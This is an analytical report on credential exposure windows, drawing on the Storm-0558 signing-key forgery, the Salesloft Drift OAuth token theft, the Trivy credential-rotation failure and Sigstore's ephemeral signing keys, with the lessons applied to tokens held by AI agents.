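The first known forgery came 26 months after the key's planned retirement. The key was 2,645 days old when Microsoft finished blocking it, about 88 times the 30 days that NIST's 2025 draft would allow for a key shared by many customers. The Board recommends rotating keys automatically at short intervals, such as monthly, and monitoring the rotation system. Automation makes frequent rotation practical because the work and the risk no longer grow in proportion to the number of rotations.

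According to the Board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished automating it and set up alerts for old keys. Rotation might not have prevented the forgeries, because a thief with continuing access to the signing system could have copied each new key. After Microsoft invalidated the key, it saw the group try and fail to make new tokens, then turn to phishing. That suggests the group had copied a key only once, but Microsoft issued the new keys from better-protected systems, so the group may instead have lost access it once had. If the group made its only copy during the 2021 intrusion, monthly rotation would have made that copy useless by about the end of September 2021, more than 19 months before the first known forgery.

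### How long the thief could use the key

The known misuse began on 15 May and lasted 43 days for organisations' mailboxes and 49 days for the last consumer accounts. The remaining lifetime r in min(r, D + R) had no effect, because verifiers ignored the key's expiry date. Detection (D) took 31 of the 49 days and revocation (R) took the other 18.

The 49 days are less than 2 per cent of the key's life, but they are only a minimum, because exposure began with the theft and nobody knows when that happened. Even the date of the first misuse is uncertain. Microsoft based its date of 15 May on its standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that misuse may have begun earlier. Thirty days before the State Department's report was 17 May, so any earlier forgeries might have left no trace. If the key was stolen during the 2021 intrusion, it was exposed for between 22 and 27 months.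 The longest possible exposure is the key's whole life of seven years and three months.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual programs reading mail. The rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this alert anyway. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June about an intruder who had first read the department's mail on 6 June.

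Revocation took so long partly because forged tokens look like stolen ones. Microsoft's investigators first assumed that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, working from Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft's investigators changed their minds on 26 June, ten days after State's report, when they found that the intruder's access matched no token in Microsoft's issuing records. Microsoft had recorded the group taking data from Commerce on 21 June.

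### How the key got out

Microsoft has not established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was made and that the attacker had a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. Nine months after the discovery, it told the Board that it was still investigating.

In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation for the theft. In that explanation, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which should have left out the key but did not. Staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 found it through an engineer's account it had taken over. Microsoft corrected the explanation in March 2024, saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thinks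 operational errors most likely let the key leave the secure environment.

The Board criticised Microsoft for leaving the September version uncorrected for months after realising it was inaccurate, because customers who believed it would think the cause was known and fixed. The Board also notes that it is still unknown whether the group took other keys, although Microsoft found no sign that any were used.

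Microsoft no longer has logs that could show the theft. The Board wants cloud companies to log all access to signing keys, and to keep the logs for as long as a key is in use plus at least two years. That would be at least nine years for a key used for seven years, and at least 25 months for a key replaced monthly. Frequent rotation therefore also makes a theft easier to investigate.

### Forged tokens for agents

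An issuer of agent tokens depends on its signing key in the same way, however short-lived the tokens are. A thief with AgentWrit's key could sign a new five-minute token every five minutes, or 14,112 tokens over 49 days. Each would pass all four checks that AgentWrit describes.

Proof of possession doesn't help either, because a forger can bind the token to their own key pair. The Board recommends bound tokens mainly to stop thieves from replaying genuine ones. A better defence against forgery is for the issuer to record every token it issues and for services to check that record before accepting one. Google built its identity system around such records where it could. A forged token would be missing from these records, but it would also be missing from AgentWrit's lists of revoked tokens and so would pass that check. The Board acknowledges that issuance records don't work for third-party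 services that rely on a cloud company's tokens. Agents use many such services, and the age of the issuer's key matters most there.

Like NIST, the Board would limit how many customers depend on one signing key. Oracle's cloud gives each customer its own key pair. Amazon's gives each user or role separate credentials and uses them to derive narrowly scoped keys for signing individual requests.

Forged agent tokens may be harder to notice than forged email logins. The State Department's rule compared the programs reading each mailbox with those that normally read it. An agent that runs once for two minutes has no past behaviour to compare, so a company would have to compare it with other agents doing the same kind of task. The company could more easily check whether each agent named in a token was ever launched.

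### What Microsoft has changed

During the response, Microsoft revoked every valid consumer signing key, issued new ones and moved them to the more secure store it used for organisations' keys. It reported no further misuse of its signing keys, although replacing keys during an intrusion can fail, as it did at the software project Trivy in 2026.

In November 2023 Microsoft announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek reported that the company promised to move signing keys into hardware security modules, which store keys and sign with them, and to replace the keys automatically and often, with no human access. By September 2024, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), Microsoft had updated both issuers, in its public and US government clouds, to generate, store and rotate their token-signing keys in these modules.

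Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even while processing it. A crash dump taken from outside such a machine should be unreadable. An intruder might still be able to request signatures, as with Ephyr's separate signing process.

In its November 2025 progress report, Microsoft said it had moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign for Entra ID to confidential computing, and rated its work on signing keys as "significant progress". Its standard libraries, meant to prevent the kind of mistake the mail teams made, were checking more than 94 per cent of Entra ID tokens inside the company. Microsoft also reported that stateful validation, which can expose forgeries, covered a high share of "critical tokens".

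Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three nearing completion and twelve with significant progress, all by the company's own count. Its summary gives no separate status for signing keys, and the company's stated aim of "rapid and automatic rotation" does not specify a number of days. The summary also presents Entra identities as a way to authenticate and govern companies' AI agents. Those agents will depend on Entra ID's signing keys, so how often Microsoft replaces the keys also matters to the agents' owners.

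## The tokens stolen from the Drift chat agent, 2025

In August 2025 a thief used OAuth tokens stolen from the software company Salesloft to copy records from hundreds of other companies. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they keep sales contacts and support cases, and some had connected it to their email. Salesloft held the tokens for these connections on its own servers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

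The stolen tokens were genuine, unlike the ones Storm-0558 forged. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then into Drift's servers on AWS, and took the tokens from there. The intruder therefore did not have to trick the chat agent.

### How a refresh token extends access

When an administrator connects an outside program such as Drift to Salesforce, they log in once and approve it. The program receives an access token and a refresh token. According to Salesforce's *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Flow*, the program exchanges the refresh token for a new access token whenever the session times out, so nobody has to log in again.

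How long this can continue depends on the connected app's refresh token setting. An older edition of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* gives the default as "valid until revoked". An administrator can instead make the token expire immediately, after a fixed period, or after a period without use.

If the access token lasts one hour, a thief who copies only that token can use it for at most an hour. (The hour is an illustration, since each customer sets its own session timeout.) If the thief also has the refresh token, the remaining lifetime r has no limit under the default setting, so the exposure window is D + R, the same as for an API key that never expires.

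An issuer can make the exchange harder by also requiring the program's client secret, but this helps only if the thief doesn't have that secret. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, found that the intruder had copied secrets from environment variables. Salesloft later replaced the client keys for all its OAuth connections.

Drift needed lasting access because website visitors could start a chat when no administrator was available to log in. If its refresh tokens had expired daily, someone at each customer would have had to reconnect it every day.

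### Twelve days of known use

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) dated the misuse of the stolen tokens. Mandiant dated the earlier intrusion.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, as far as Mandiant could trace it |
| March to June | The intruder copies code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems |
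| Not known | The intruder takes the tokens from Drift's servers |
| 8 August | First known use of the tokens on Salesforce |
| 9 August | The thief reads a few Google mailboxes with tokens for Drift Email |
| 18 August | Last known use on Salesforce |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google reports the email theft and says it has revoked those tokens |

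The thief could use the Salesforce tokens for at least 12 days, from 8 to 20 August. Salesloft announced that it had detected the problem and cut the connections on the same day, so detection (D) took nearly all of that time and revocation (R) took less than a day. The email tokens worked for about 19 days. Salesloft's first clean-up missed them because on 20 August it believed that the theft affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce. An incomplete rotation later harmed the software project Trivy too.

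Twelve days is a minimum, as the 49 days were for Microsoft's key. If the intruder copied the tokens on the first day of the intrusion, the window was 151 days. Salesloft says the intruder stole the tokens after the GitHub access, which ran until June. If the theft happened on June 30, the window was 51 days. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

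A typical expiry period would have done little to limit how long the stolen tokens worked. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* advises customers to let the refresh tokens of its command-line program expire after 90 days or less. With a response time of 12 days, a 90-day token stolen at a random moment stays useful for 11.2 days on average, compared with 12 days for a token that never expires.

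Cloudflare (2025), a victim that runs networks and security services for websites, recorded the thief's first login to its Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next two days the thief listed the kinds of records there, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. After nearly 48 hours of inactivity, the thief came back on 16 August to count the support cases. The next morning the thief copied the text of the cases in a bulk export that took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it.

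A one-hour access token, without a refresh token, would have lasted long enough for that export but not for the four and a half days of preparation. At Cloudflare's pace, exporting data from 700 victims one after another would take about 39 hours, so the thief would have had to run about 40 exports at a time to finish within an hour. Software can do that, but the thief would have had to prepare the queries in advance without first studying each victim, and so many large exports in one hour might have been easier to notice.

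### More credentials in the stolen records

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Customers often paste credentials into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen support cases. It replaced them and saw no suspicious use of them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told customers that its stolen case text might also contain credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

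Each of these credentials had its own exposure window, and revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August did not close it. The thief took Cloudflare's 104 tokens on 17 August. Cloudflare was still replacing tokens between 26 and 29 August, so some may have been exposed for 12 days. Customers who had pasted in a password for another service had to change it themselves, and Cloudflare notified them on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

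The thief was already testing stolen credentials during the main theft. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thief tested an API token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. The test failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare suspects the token may have come from another Drift customer.

The Drift theft may have led to a second one. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that ShinyHunters, a member of the group that says it carried out the Drift theft, claims secrets from that theft were used to break into Gainsight. The attackers' claim is the only evidence for this. If it is true, at least one credential in the stolen data still worked two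 months after Salesloft had revoked the Drift tokens. TechRadar also puts the Drift theft at about 760 Salesforce accounts and 1.5 billion records.

### A valid token that failed

The thief also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, which sells login and identity software. The token was genuine, but Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from certain network addresses, and the thief's address was not one of them. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits this single control with preventing a breach.

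Other customers could have done the same, because Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses. The thief connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A thief who stayed on Drift's own servers could have sent the requests from approved addresses, so the restriction works best against a token that is copied and used from another machine. Proof of possession, which Okta also sells and recommends, has the same limit.

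### Cutting every connection at once

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens in less than a day, but repairing the connections took weeks. At first, an administrator at each customer only had to open Drift's settings, disconnect Salesforce, log in and approve Drift again. Then Salesforce disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, the messaging service Slack and the marketing tool Pardot while the investigation continued.

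By the end of August, Salesforce had also cut off Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, though nobody had found any misuse of it. Sales staff could still send emails and make calls, but Salesloft no longer recorded them in Salesforce, and its pages for deals and forecasts were unavailable or out of date. SecurityWeek reports that the connection was restored on 7 September. Salesloft's staff still had to contact each customer and reconcile the two sets of records before data could flow again.

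Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September to strengthen its security and brought it back on 16 September. The chat agent was missing from customers' websites for those 11 days, and some connections to other services came back later.

Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in the connected application. Salesloft could only ask them to, so how long each key stayed exposed depended on how quickly the customer read the notice.

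Cloudflare did more than Salesloft asked. It disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, including those with no link to Drift, and set each one up again with new secrets and stricter controls. It now replaces those secrets every week. If that also cancels the tokens issued under them, a token copied in a single theft would work for at most seven days, or three and a half on average. The stolen Drift token worked on Cloudflare's account for at least eight days, from the first login to the mass revocation.

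### New rules for refresh tokens

In 2026 Salesforce began to require stricter controls from companies whose software connects to it. Lightico, one of these companies, says Salesforce notified them on 27 May and set a fixed deadline of 25 June. Docusign (2026) lists four controls: a check called PKCE that protects the first login, network address limits for refresh tokens, refresh token rotation, and a 30-day limit on unused refresh tokens.

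Refresh token rotation would probably have changed the Drift theft the most. With rotation, each exchange returns a new refresh token along with a new access token, and the old refresh token stops working. If a thief copies a refresh token and Drift makes the next exchange, the thief's copy stops working, which takes an hour or less on a busy connection with one-hour access tokens. If the thief makes the exchange first, Drift's copy stops working instead, and the customer's connection breaks. The thief keeps access until somebody investigates, but hundreds of connections failing within a few days would be hard to overlook.

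The idle limit would not have stopped the Drift thief on any connection in regular use, because each exchange of the refresh token restarts the 30 days. The limit removes forgotten connections, but it also breaks ones that people use only occasionally. The software company Nintex suggests that customers avoid this by running a scheduled job about every 25 days, which defeats the limit's purpose by keeping the refresh token of an otherwise unused connection valid indefinitely.

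Customers had to do some of the changeover work themselves. Bauernfeind, of the data company Qlik, told users of its Salesforce connector that they would have to change a setting and log in again by hand, no earlier than 5 May 2026, and that Qlik could not do this for them.

### How agents store their credentials

Salesloft could at least cancel its customers' OAuth tokens centrally. Many agents use static keys, which cannot be cancelled that way. The figures Ganesan cites for agents' tools come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer works for Astrix Security, which sells products for managing agents' credentials. He searched GitHub for MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. He then downloaded the README file, which explains how to set up the software, from 5,205 repositories and had a language model sort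 them.

About 30 per cent of the repositories did not hold real servers, so the results probably describe around 3,600. According to the model, 88 per cent of servers need credentials, with 53 per cent using static keys, 8.5 per cent using OAuth and 26.4 per cent mentioning credentials that it could not classify. Among the classified servers, 86 per cent use static keys, so the headline figure of 53 per cent may be too low. A README shows how to install a server but not how many people run it or how often they change the key, so Skverer's description of these keys as long-lived and rarely rotated is a reasonable assumption that he did not measure.

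The tokens stolen from Drift were OAuth tokens, although Skverer treats OAuth as the secure alternative. An OAuth connection whose refresh token never expires lasts as long as a static key. Its advantages are that the issuer can cancel it centrally and users can give each program its own limited access.

NIST's complaint that people leave static keys unprotected also applies to these servers. Skverer found that 79 per cent of the servers that use API keys take them from environment variables. The security consultancy Trail of Bits describes MCP software that keeps long-term credentials in plain-text files in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Other users of the same computer can sometimes read these files, and backup software may copy them to the cloud.

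Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* covers chatbots that employees have connected to company systems, such as custom versions of ChatGPT. It reports that 51 per cent of these chatbots' external actions, the connections through which they use other services, rely on hard-coded credentials. It also reports that 65.4 per cent of the chatbots had never been used, though their access remained active. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, took the figures from its customers' systems and gives no sample size. The figures exclude agents that run on employees' computers or as cloud services.

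Itamar Apelblat, the company's chief executive, explained why the keys are hard-coded in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. Pasting in a key is the quickest way to make a demonstration work, he said, and the business staff who build many of these chatbots know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth. Keys for unused chatbots are the easiest to revoke, because nothing stops working. If the services that accept these keys had a 30-day idle limit like Salesforce's, it would remove the unused ones automatically.

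A third company in this market, Akeyless, surveyed 400 IT and security leaders for a 2026 report. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* summarises the results. Every organisation surveyed used some persistent credentials for its agents, and only 45 per cent used any short-lived ones. The first figure is less surprising because the survey counted OAuth tokens as persistent.

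The same organisations estimated that they would take 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week more to contain and repair the damage, which makes D + R about seven and a half days. At Drift, detection took at least 12 days and revoking the Salesforce tokens took less than one. The 14-hour estimate may be optimistic, since the organisations were judging themselves. The estimate of a week is easier to believe, because only 44 per cent said they knew where all their agents' credentials were.

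## The failed credential rotation at Trivy, 2026

On 19 March 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a popular free program that checks software for known security flaws. They used access left over from a theft three weeks earlier. Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, knew about that theft and had begun replacing its credentials on 1 March. Aqua removed the malicious version, but the attackers got in again on 22 March.

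### One token for 33 workflows

Aqua keeps Trivy's code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions to build and publish new versions. Actions runs workflows, which are scripts that start automatically when, for example, somebody proposes a code change. Each job in a workflow runs on a machine called a runner, which receives the secrets the job needs.

Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, dates the theft to 27 February. An outsider proposed a change to Trivy, and a misconfigured workflow ran the outsider's code with access to Aqua's secrets. The code read the runner's memory and copied an access token for aqua-bot, Aqua's automation account. At least 33 workflows shared this token, which could apparently write to repositories across the organisation. Proulx's employer, Boost Security, had spotted the faulty workflow three months earlier.

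Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, attributes the theft of the token to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw and dates it to 28 February. Proulx writes that another account had already stolen the token and that the bot only tested it that day. The attacker then used the token to make Trivy's repository private and delete most of its past releases.

The timeline below also draws on Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and GitHub's security advisory for the attack, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026).

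| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | An attacker copies the shared token | Proulx |
| 28 February | A bot uses the token to take over Trivy's repository | Sharma |
| 28 February, about 06:08 | Aqua apparently replaces the token, and a scheduled job begins to fail | Proulx |
| 1 March | Aqua discloses the theft and rotates its credentials, which takes a few days | Aqua Security, GitHub |
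| 1 March, 18:06 | The scheduled job works again | Proulx |
| 19 March, 17:43 | Attackers start publishing malicious code | Aqua Security |
| 19 March, 20:38 | Aqua's stated time of containment | Aqua Security |
| 20 March, 05:40 | The last of the malicious code from 19 March is gone | GitHub |
| 22 March, 15:43 | Attackers publish more malicious versions | GitHub |
| 22 March, 21:40 | Attackers make internal Aqua repositories public | Aqua Security |

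### How the attackers kept their access

Aqua Security has confirmed that the rotation failed, but it has given two explanations. It writes in its blog post that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and left the attackers with working credentials, which suggests that somebody missed one or more of them. According to GitHub's advisory, the rotation "was not atomic", meaning that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at the same moment, so the attackers "could have" used one that still worked to steal the new ones. Both explanations may be true, and a complete list of credentials would have solved only the problem of missed ones.

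Suppose a thief has copied two tokens. Token A can change and run workflows. Token B publishes releases, and the owner stores it as a secret for the workflows to use.

1. The owner issues a new publishing token, B2, stores it in place of B and revokes B.
2. The thief uses A to run a workflow that needs the publishing token, and copies B2 from the runner's memory.
3. The owner issues A2 and revokes A.
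4. Both stolen tokens are now useless and the owner's checklist is complete, but the thief still has B2.

If B2 can change workflows too, the thief can use it to read A2 and recover everything.

Replacing A before B would have been safe, because the thief would have lost the ability to read secrets before B2 existed. An owner replacing credentials one at a time should therefore never issue a new one while a stolen one can still read it. If A and B can each read the other's replacement, no order is safe, and the owner has to revoke both before issuing either. Aqua was probably in that position, since one token had broad access and dozens of workflows used it. The same would be true of a company whose agents can read the store that holds each other's credentials.

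Outside investigators have tried to determine which credential still worked after the rotation. Proulx first wrote that Aqua had never replaced the stolen aqua-bot token, but withdrew the claim after another researcher, Adnan Khan, found that a scheduled job using it had failed six times in a row before recovering. This happens when someone revokes a token before installing its replacement. The indirect evidence suggests that the token stopped working within about 30 hours of the theft. Proulx says it is still unclear how the attackers got back in.

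Phoenix Security's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites an analysis that traces part of the 22 March attack to a different service account with access to both Aqua's public and internal repositories. Aqua's own description of the incident does not mention it. Robert (2026), a blogger who followed the case, notes that Aqua has not published how many credentials it missed, or why.

The formula min(r, D + R) understates the exposure here because it applies to only one credential. For the token stolen in February, D + R was apparently little more than a day, but the attackers had access until at least 22 March, 23 days after the theft, probably because they had moved on to other credentials. The rotation apparently did end the use of the token that the bot had taken, so Robert's argument that a botched rotation is worse than none seems too strong, but he is right that people wrongly believed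 for 18 days that the incident was over.

### What revoking everything first would have cost

Aqua could have revoked every credential at once, then checked its workflows for anything the attackers had left behind before issuing new credentials. Until it issued them, workflows that needed the revoked credentials would have failed.

The job that updates Trivy's data about known security flaws was down for about 36 hours, which gives an idea of the disruption that reissuing every credential would have caused. Trivy's database of flaws is rebuilt daily, so if reissuing had taken three days, users' scans would still have run but would have missed flaws published in that time. Aqua would also have had to delay the new version of Trivy that it released on 3 March.

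Such an outage is minor compared with what followed, though Aqua could not have known this on 1 March. Companies have good reason to fear these outages, and Microsoft had stopped rotating its consumer signing keys altogether after one. But after a theft, the usual period when old and new credentials both work gives the thief time to copy the new ones.

A company can reduce the downtime by first revoking only the credentials that can read or change other credentials, then replacing the rest one at a time. But it has to know which credentials have that access, and a token that 33 workflows share is hard to classify.

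After the second attack, Aqua did invalidate all previously issued credentials, according to *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), a maintainer's closing statement. When the statement appeared, the team was only "gradually resuming normal operation", starting with the vulnerability data. Aqua had also spent that time on an investigation and an outside security review, so the reset caused only part of the delay.

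### Twelve hours of malicious code

Many developers run Trivy through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub workflows. They choose a version by its tag, a label such as 0.33.1 that points to one state of the code. Anyone with write access can normally move a tag. The attackers moved nearly all of trivy-action's tags to malicious code, so workflows that had used the same version for years ran that code the next time they started.

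The attackers rewrote 76 of 77 tags, according to Aqua and Microsoft (2026). Proulx gives 75 of 76, and Aqua's description of the method also refers to 75. Robert notes that the numbering varies between sources, all of which report that one tag, 0.35.0, was left unchanged. Aqua says this was because it had turned on a GitHub feature that locks new releases before it published 0.35.0, and because the tag already pointed to the code that the attackers were using as their base. The attackers also rewrote all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner, and published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4.

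The malicious code in both GitHub tools searched for credentials in the runner's memory or in more than 50 places on its disk. It encrypted what it found, sent it away, and then ran the real scan, so users saw normal results.

Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38, just under three hours after the attack began. According to the advisory, however, malicious copies of setup-trivy stayed available for about four hours and those of trivy-action for about twelve, until 05:40 the next morning. The malicious Trivy program was available for about three hours. On 22 March the attackers put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software, where they stayed for about ten hours. According to Phoenix Security, a mirror of Docker Hub kept serving copies after Aqua removed the originals.

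More than 10,000 workflow files refer to trivy-action, but only workflows that ran during those hours could have lost secrets. Phoenix Security reports that the attackers used stolen publishing tokens to put a self-spreading program into at least 47 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft saw the same campaign reach the security scanner KICS on 23 March and LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models, a day later.

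Aqua told everyone who might have run the malicious code to replace every secret their workflows could reach. They had to work out the order in which to do this, as Aqua had on 1 March, but they knew less about what the attackers held. Sharma's tests shortened the list a little by showing that only the secrets a workflow refers to are loaded into the runner's memory.

The clean-up also caused outages, because Aqua deleted the rewritten tags and broke workflows that depended on them. Aqua could not recreate trivy-action's tags under the same names because GitHub now treated the attackers' versions as locked releases. It republished the originals with a "v" in front of their names, and users had to edit their workflows. Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that only a few of the foundation's projects used Trivy's action, yet its staff responded with wider restrictions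 on outside actions.

### The signing key from 2019

Aqua signs Trivy's Linux packages with GPG. Proulx reports that the signing key dates from 2019 and the release workflow writes it to the runner's disk unencrypted. On 19 March the attackers' code ran inside that workflow, which also held the key's passphrase. The report that the key was exposed therefore looks sound, though it is inferred from how the workflow operates, without evidence that anyone copied the key.

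It is less certain whether the attackers took the key. Phoenix Security says they did. Aqua Security describes an attempt to steal GPG keys by another route, through malicious workflows in three other repositories, and marks the theft "not yet confirmed". Proulx's advice to treat the key as compromised is sensible, because Aqua would have no record of packages signed with a stolen copy, just as Microsoft had no record of Storm-0558's tokens.

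Replacing a package-signing key takes more work than replacing a token, because the trusted copies of the public key are on users' machines. The owner has to publish a new public key and sign the packages again. Every user then has to install the new key and remove the old one. Companies that have changed such keys without any theft show how much this asks:

- ConSol's *Labs Repository GPG Key Rotation* (2026) announced that the company had signed all its existing packages again. It warned users of Debian and Ubuntu Linux to expect a missing-key error at their next update.
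- GitHub (2026) gave Linux users of its command-line program about five months to repeat the installation steps before the old key expired.
- Falco, a security tool, offered a file containing both the old and new keys, so that updates would work before and after the changeover.
- GitLab (2026) extended the life of its existing key, because a new one would have required every user to replace the key they trusted.

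After a theft, most of these ways of easing the change are unsafe. Five months' notice gives the thief five months to use the stolen key, and a file with both keys keeps the stolen one trusted. Extending the old key's life would be worse. The owner can stop using the old key at once, but machines without the new key will then reject genuine updates, including security fixes. Machines whose owners never act will go on accepting the thief's signatures, so the revocation delay R varies by machine and never ends for some.

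The owner must also check that old packages are genuine before signing them again. A GPG signature doesn't help much, because whoever holds the key can choose the signing date. For Trivy 0.69.2, the advisory relied instead on a second signature made through Sigstore, whose public log showed that Aqua had signed the release on 1 March, before the attack.

It is unclear whether Aqua has replaced the 2019 key. Trivy's documentation for version 0.71.0 describes packages signed with both Sigstore and GPG. Aqua's statement that all earlier credentials are invalid can be true of tokens, because Aqua and its suppliers check them. For a signing key, it would also depend on whether every user has stopped trusting the old key.

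### What per-job credentials would have changed

GitHub already gives each workflow job its own token, which normally works only in that job's repository and expires when the job ends. If the faulty workflow had held only this kind of token in February, the stolen token would have expired before the bot tested it the next day. The attackers could not have used it to reach the separate repositories of trivy-action and setup-trivy. Aqua would also have had no shared token to replace, and the stolen access would have ended once Aqua had fixed the workflow and the last affected job had finished.

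Per-job credentials would not have stopped the outsider's code from running. While the job lasted, that code could have done whatever the job's token allowed, and any malicious workflow it added would have outlived the token. Per-job credentials also would not have protected a release that the attackers controlled. Proulx estimates that building a release takes about 40 minutes, which is more than enough time for a script to use a fresh publishing credential, as attackers did at TanStack two months later. Trivy's users would still have lost any long-lived secrets in their own workflows.

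Aqua has said it is moving away from long-lived tokens. SUSE, a Linux company, published a list of changes to Trivy that includes replacing the old shared token in one release workflow. Linux packages are now published through a workflow in their own repository. That may be an attempt to give each job less access, though it is unclear from the list whether the new tokens are short-lived.

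## Sigstore: signing keys that live for minutes

Aqua could show that Trivy 0.69.2 was genuine because it had signed that release through Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. Someone who signs with Sigstore makes a new key each time and discards it minutes later, so there is no stored key to steal. But people must be able to check the signature for as long as anyone installs the software, so Sigstore keeps a public record of when each signer signed.

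The 2022 paper *Sigstore* describes a design meant to make signing easy enough that most developers will do it, and reports 2.2 million signatures. Nine months after the paper's first draft, Sigstore reported 6 million entries in its log. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, by Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, gives a figure of 46 million signatures within 13 months of the 2021 release, which does not fit Sigstore's own counts. Researchers can now make their own counts using a searchable copy of the log that Google hosts, which Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025) introduced in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*. The main registries for Python, JavaScript and Java packages support Sigstore signatures. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports more than 270,000 Python package files with signed statements of origin.

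### Signing and checking a release

Suppose Alice wants to sign a new release of her program. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the steps.

1. Alice logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which gives her signing program a token stating who she is. An automated job gets its token from the platform that runs it.
2. The program makes a key pair in memory. It never writes the private key to disk or sends it to Sigstore.
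3. The program sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token, records the new certificate in a public log and returns it. The certificate links the public key to Alice's account and expires after ten minutes.
5. The program signs the release.
6. The program sends the signature, the certificate and a fingerprint of the release to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor records them and returns a signed statement of the time.
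7. The program discards the private key.

Rekor's operator cannot quietly edit old entries. The log combines the fingerprints of all its entries, pair by pair, into a single value. Changing any old entry would change that value, and anyone who had saved an earlier value could notice.

Two years later, Bob downloads the release. His software must already be set to accept Alice as this program's signer. It checks that Fulcio signed the certificate, that the certificate names Alice and appears in Fulcio's log, and that the signature matches the file. It also checks that Alice signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid, so its later expiry doesn't matter.

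If Bob's software rejected every expired certificate, as a service rejects an expired access token, Alice's signature would be useless after ten minutes. Older signing systems avoid this with certificates that last for years. According to Sigstore's notes on Fulcio, the signer must then re-sign every file before the certificate expires, usually with long notice periods and an overlap when both old and new signatures are in use.

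### Backdated signatures

A digital signature does not prove when it was made, so someone who steals a GPG key can put any date on a new signature.

Suppose a company has signed a release every month since January 2021 with the same key. A thief copies the key just after release 50, and the company finds out just after release 60. In between, the thief adds malicious code to a copy of release 23, signs it and dates the signature November 2022, when the real release 23 came out. Users' computers accept the forgery because the key is right and the date is plausible.

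The company has to revoke the key, but 60 legitimate signatures depend on it. What happens to those signatures depends on whether anyone else recorded when the company made them.

| Evidence of signing time | What users' software rejects | Honest releases rejected | Forged release 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything signed with the key | 60 | Rejected |
| None | Signatures dated after the theft | 10 | Accepted |
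| Trusted timestamps, date of theft known | Signatures timestamped after the theft | 10 | Rejected |
| Trusted timestamps, theft dated only to within a year | Signatures timestamped after the earliest possible theft | 22 | Rejected |

A trusted timestamp is a statement, signed by an independent service, that a signature existed at a given time. The documentation for Cilock, a signing tool, gives the same reason for using timestamps, which is that signatures made before a theft stay trustworthy. Neither the thief nor the company can get a timestamp for 2022 in 2025, so the company needs to collect timestamps from the start. It also needs to know roughly when the theft happened. A software company that never found this out, as Microsoft never did, might have to reject everything it had signed with the key.

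With Sigstore, every release has its own key. A thief who copies the key for release 50 has at most ten minutes to use it. After that, any new signature gets a timestamp outside the certificate's validity period, and Bob's software rejects it. The theft doesn't affect the other 59 releases, and the company has nothing to revoke for them.

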